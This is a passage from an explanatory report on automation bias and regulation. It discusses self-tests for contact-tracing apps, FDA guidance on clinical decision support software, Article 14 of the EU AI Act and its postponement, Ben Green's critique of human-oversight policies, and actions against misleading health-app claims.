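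The self-test should send an invented encounter through the whole calculation, from the infected person's code to the warning, and check that a warning comes out. This would have exposed the fault in Japan's COCOA app within a day. A light showing only whether Bluetooth is on would have missed it, because COCOA was still recording nearby phones during its four-month failure.

The invented encounter used in an app's self-test should score just high enough to deserve a warning. The NHS app had a threshold of 900 when its developers had intended 180. A test encounter that scored 200 would have revealed the mistake by failing to trigger a warning, whereas one that scored 2,000 would have triggered a warning and hidden it. Even a well-designed self-test can't show how many real encounters the app misses, for example when a phone is at the bottom of a bag, so the screen should not present a pass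 as good news about the user's health.

To test the new screen, researchers could randomly assign app users to the old or the new version. After a week without a warning, they would ask users how likely they are to have been exposed, and later count how many of those with symptoms took a test. They would also have to count how many users stayed at home after a real warning and how many deleted the app, because the new screen would only replace over-reliance with under-reliance if people who read that the app misses most exposures also started to ignore its warnings.

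## Rules on human review and on health claims for software

A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may avoid the ones that make people check the software's output, so regulators have a reason to intervene. Some rules require that a person can review the output, on the assumption that people catch errors when they have the chance. Others limit what a company may claim about its software, so that people do not trust it too much.

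### How the FDA uses automation bias

Developers of medical devices often need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. Since 2016, US law has exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
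3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this law, uses automation bias to interpret the fourth criterion. The more automated the software and the more urgent the decision, the less likely the FDA is to accept that a professional can review the advice. Software for urgent decisions is therefore a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of an alarm for stroke or sepsis. Software that reads mammograms is a device in any case, because it analyses images.

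The FDA gives closer scrutiny to software that people may follow without checking, but does not forbid it. The agency states without qualification that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one 2004 conference paper. Later evidence on time pressure is mixed, but the rule is still reasonable because, even without automation bias, a doctor can't check the software's advice without time to look at the evidence behind it.

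### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version, with changes, on 29 January.

| Type of software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of a list | Device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
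| Gives a risk score for a disease | Device | The same leniency for some scores, such as long-term heart risk, but not for risk in the next 24 hours |
| Supports urgent decisions | Device | Device |

The FDA supported its stricter position on single recommendations by arguing that users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. This argument appears in the 2022 guidance, which Innolitics reproduces in *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, but not in the 2026 version.

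The new leniency applies only when a single option is appropriate, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide when that is the case. The software may be most dangerous when it has wrongly ruled out the alternatives. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program has overlooked something, a doctor who sees only one drug may not think of another. A list would at least prompt a comparison, though it wouldn't help if the right drug were missing.

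The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington doesn't think it is a fundamental change. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, and questions whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. Gonzalez and Newberger also think developers can now disclose less about how their software works. The FDA wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user, which could make checking easier.

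A bigger weakness is that the FDA mostly assumes review will happen. In its examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. Developers may need to test this with users "in some cases", but they do not generally have to show how many wrong recommendations real doctors catch, so a program with an excellent explanation could meet the fourth criterion even if nobody reads it.

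The exemption covers only software for professionals, so software that gives patients recommendations is a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some of these products under other policies. According to Covington, the January revision did not clarify how the FDA will treat health chatbots and symptom checkers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets more direct rules on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that supplies such a system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable them to remain aware that people may follow the output too readily or without thinking, a tendency the law calls automation bias.

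These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this part of it:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

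Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So in December 2026, no company has to follow Article 14. Employers do have a duty to promote their staff's knowledge of AI, but the same regulation weakened it. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, and now they have to support its development.

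The AI Act requires the hospital to choose competent people for oversight, but Article 14 gives the supplier the duty to make them aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that the supplier should not hold it alone. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls the workload, the training and who answers for mistakes.

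Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to show a notice. Such notices would probably achieve little, since general warnings have the weakest record of the remedies researchers have tried. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts and regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. But a supplier anxious to comply might make overseers doubt everything and so reject good advice too.

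Such a duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not show that a reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. An inspector could instead plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but would need to plant a lot of them. If a team caught 14 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If it caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%. The inspector would also have to plant correct outputs that look odd, or a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

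### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks the policies can even make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

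Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify that choice, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Defenders of oversight can reply that reviewers often fail because of their working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green himself as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If so, they might do much better with enough time and information, and the authority to overrule the software. The nurse in San Francisco noticed that 39 pills were too many, but the colleague she wanted to ask was busy. A rule that guaranteed her a second opinion might have prevented the overdose.

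The experiments only partly support this reply. People catch more errors when they know the task well or when checking is easy. But in the study by Beck and colleagues, people checking company figures missed most of the errors that violated the definitions shown on their screens. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, specialists often followed altered advice that they were free to reject. Time, information and authority are probably necessary for good review, but they are not always enough.

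Green's proposal and this reply are compatible. A hospital that believes its doctors can catch the software's errors can test whether they do before relying on them. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 explicitly requires such a test. The AI Act does require two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and with exceptions for the police and border control.

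### Melanoma apps and a contraceptive app

Rules on health claims apply before anyone reviews an app's output. In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced cases against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, and the app rated their risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked evidence that the apps could do this. MelApp's seller agreed to pay $17,930, and some of Mole Detective's sellers agreed to pay $3,930. They also agreed not to claim that a product detects melanoma unless tests on people support the claim.

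A false "low risk" result could do serious harm by giving the user a reason not to see a doctor. Joel Wolf and colleagues tested four apps of this type in 2013, and three of them rated at least 30% of melanomas as no cause for concern.

One of the five commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, voted against the settlements. She argued that a health app can be valuable without being as accurate as a doctor, and that the FTC should not demand too much evidence if the seller makes the app's limits clear. As with chatbots, whether a mediocre app does good depends on what its users would have done without it. But people can't judge whether to use it if the seller exaggerates how well it works.

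Natural Cycles, an app that uses a woman's temperature to predict the days on which she could become pregnant, had much better evidence. In August 2018 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) still ruled that a Facebook advertisement was misleading to call it "highly accurate" and a "clinically tested alternative to birth control". In the company's own research, about one woman in 100 became pregnant per year with perfect use and about seven in 100 with ordinary use. Users had to take their temperature on most mornings, enter it correctly, and use protection or avoid sex on the days the app marked.

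The company's claim was more accurate for perfect use of the app than for typical use. Tests of health chatbots on complete, well-written cases have the same problem, because they measure performance with ideal input rather than typical input. Earlier that month, the FDA had allowed Natural Cycles to be sold as a contraceptive, so regulators can reasonably approve a product and still object to its advertising.

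### Recent action on health software

In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure, which can help a hospital decide how carefully its staff should check the summaries.

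In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP marketed the estimate as a wellness feature, and wellness products are mostly exempt from the rules for medical devices. The FDA said that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the company describes it.

Six months later the FDA largely abandoned that position. Gonzalez and Newberger write that its new guidance on wellness products "guts" the warning letter. The guidance, issued on the same day as the one on decision support, allows wristbands to estimate blood pressure if the company presents the numbers solely as wellness information. The product must not guide medical treatment or show values that look clinical unless the company has validated those values.

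The new guidance limits what companies may claim about their products, but it could still leave users confused. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range, but it may not call the reading abnormal. A person who sees "118/75" on their wrist will probably take it as a blood pressure reading and compare it with the one at the doctor's, even if the packaging mentions only wellness.

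### Governments that praise their own apps

These rules apply to governments only in some countries. The ASA can rule on paid government advertising, and in 2019 it found that advertisements by Britain's welfare ministry about Universal Credit, a benefit, were misleading. So it could have considered a complaint about an advertisement for the NHS COVID-19 app, but not about a minister's remarks at a press conference. It also can't impose fines.

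A US federal appeals court decided in 1990 that the FTC has no power over a state acting as a government, so the FTC probably cannot act against a state's advertisements for its own contact-tracing app. Australia's consumer law binds the federal government only when it carries on a business, so it almost certainly does not cover Scott Morrison's comparison of a free public health app to sunscreen. A company that made the same claim for a product it sold might have had to defend it.

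The rules on human review would not have helped much either. During the pandemic, the FDA considered software for public health contact tracing generally outside its definition of a medical device. The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and Japan's COCOA calculated its risk scores that way. Article 14 also protects people through an overseer appointed by an organisation, and someone using an app alone has no such overseer.

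Some countries passed special laws for their apps. Australia's required the health minister to report to parliament every six months on how COVIDSafe was operating and how effective it was. The law did not specify which figures to include, such as the share of close contacts the app detected, or require an independent evaluation. Swiss law went further and required the government to shut down its app if it proved insufficiently effective, but did not define "insufficiently effective".

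The EU's data protection rules require an organisation to assess the risks to people's data before it starts a project like a contact-tracing app. No similar EU rule required governments to estimate beforehand how many exposures their apps would miss.

Such a rule could have helped reveal the faulty threshold in the NHS app. If the law had required officials to publish a forecast before launch of how many alerts the app would send, and then the actual number each week, outsiders could have noticed the gap and asked about it.
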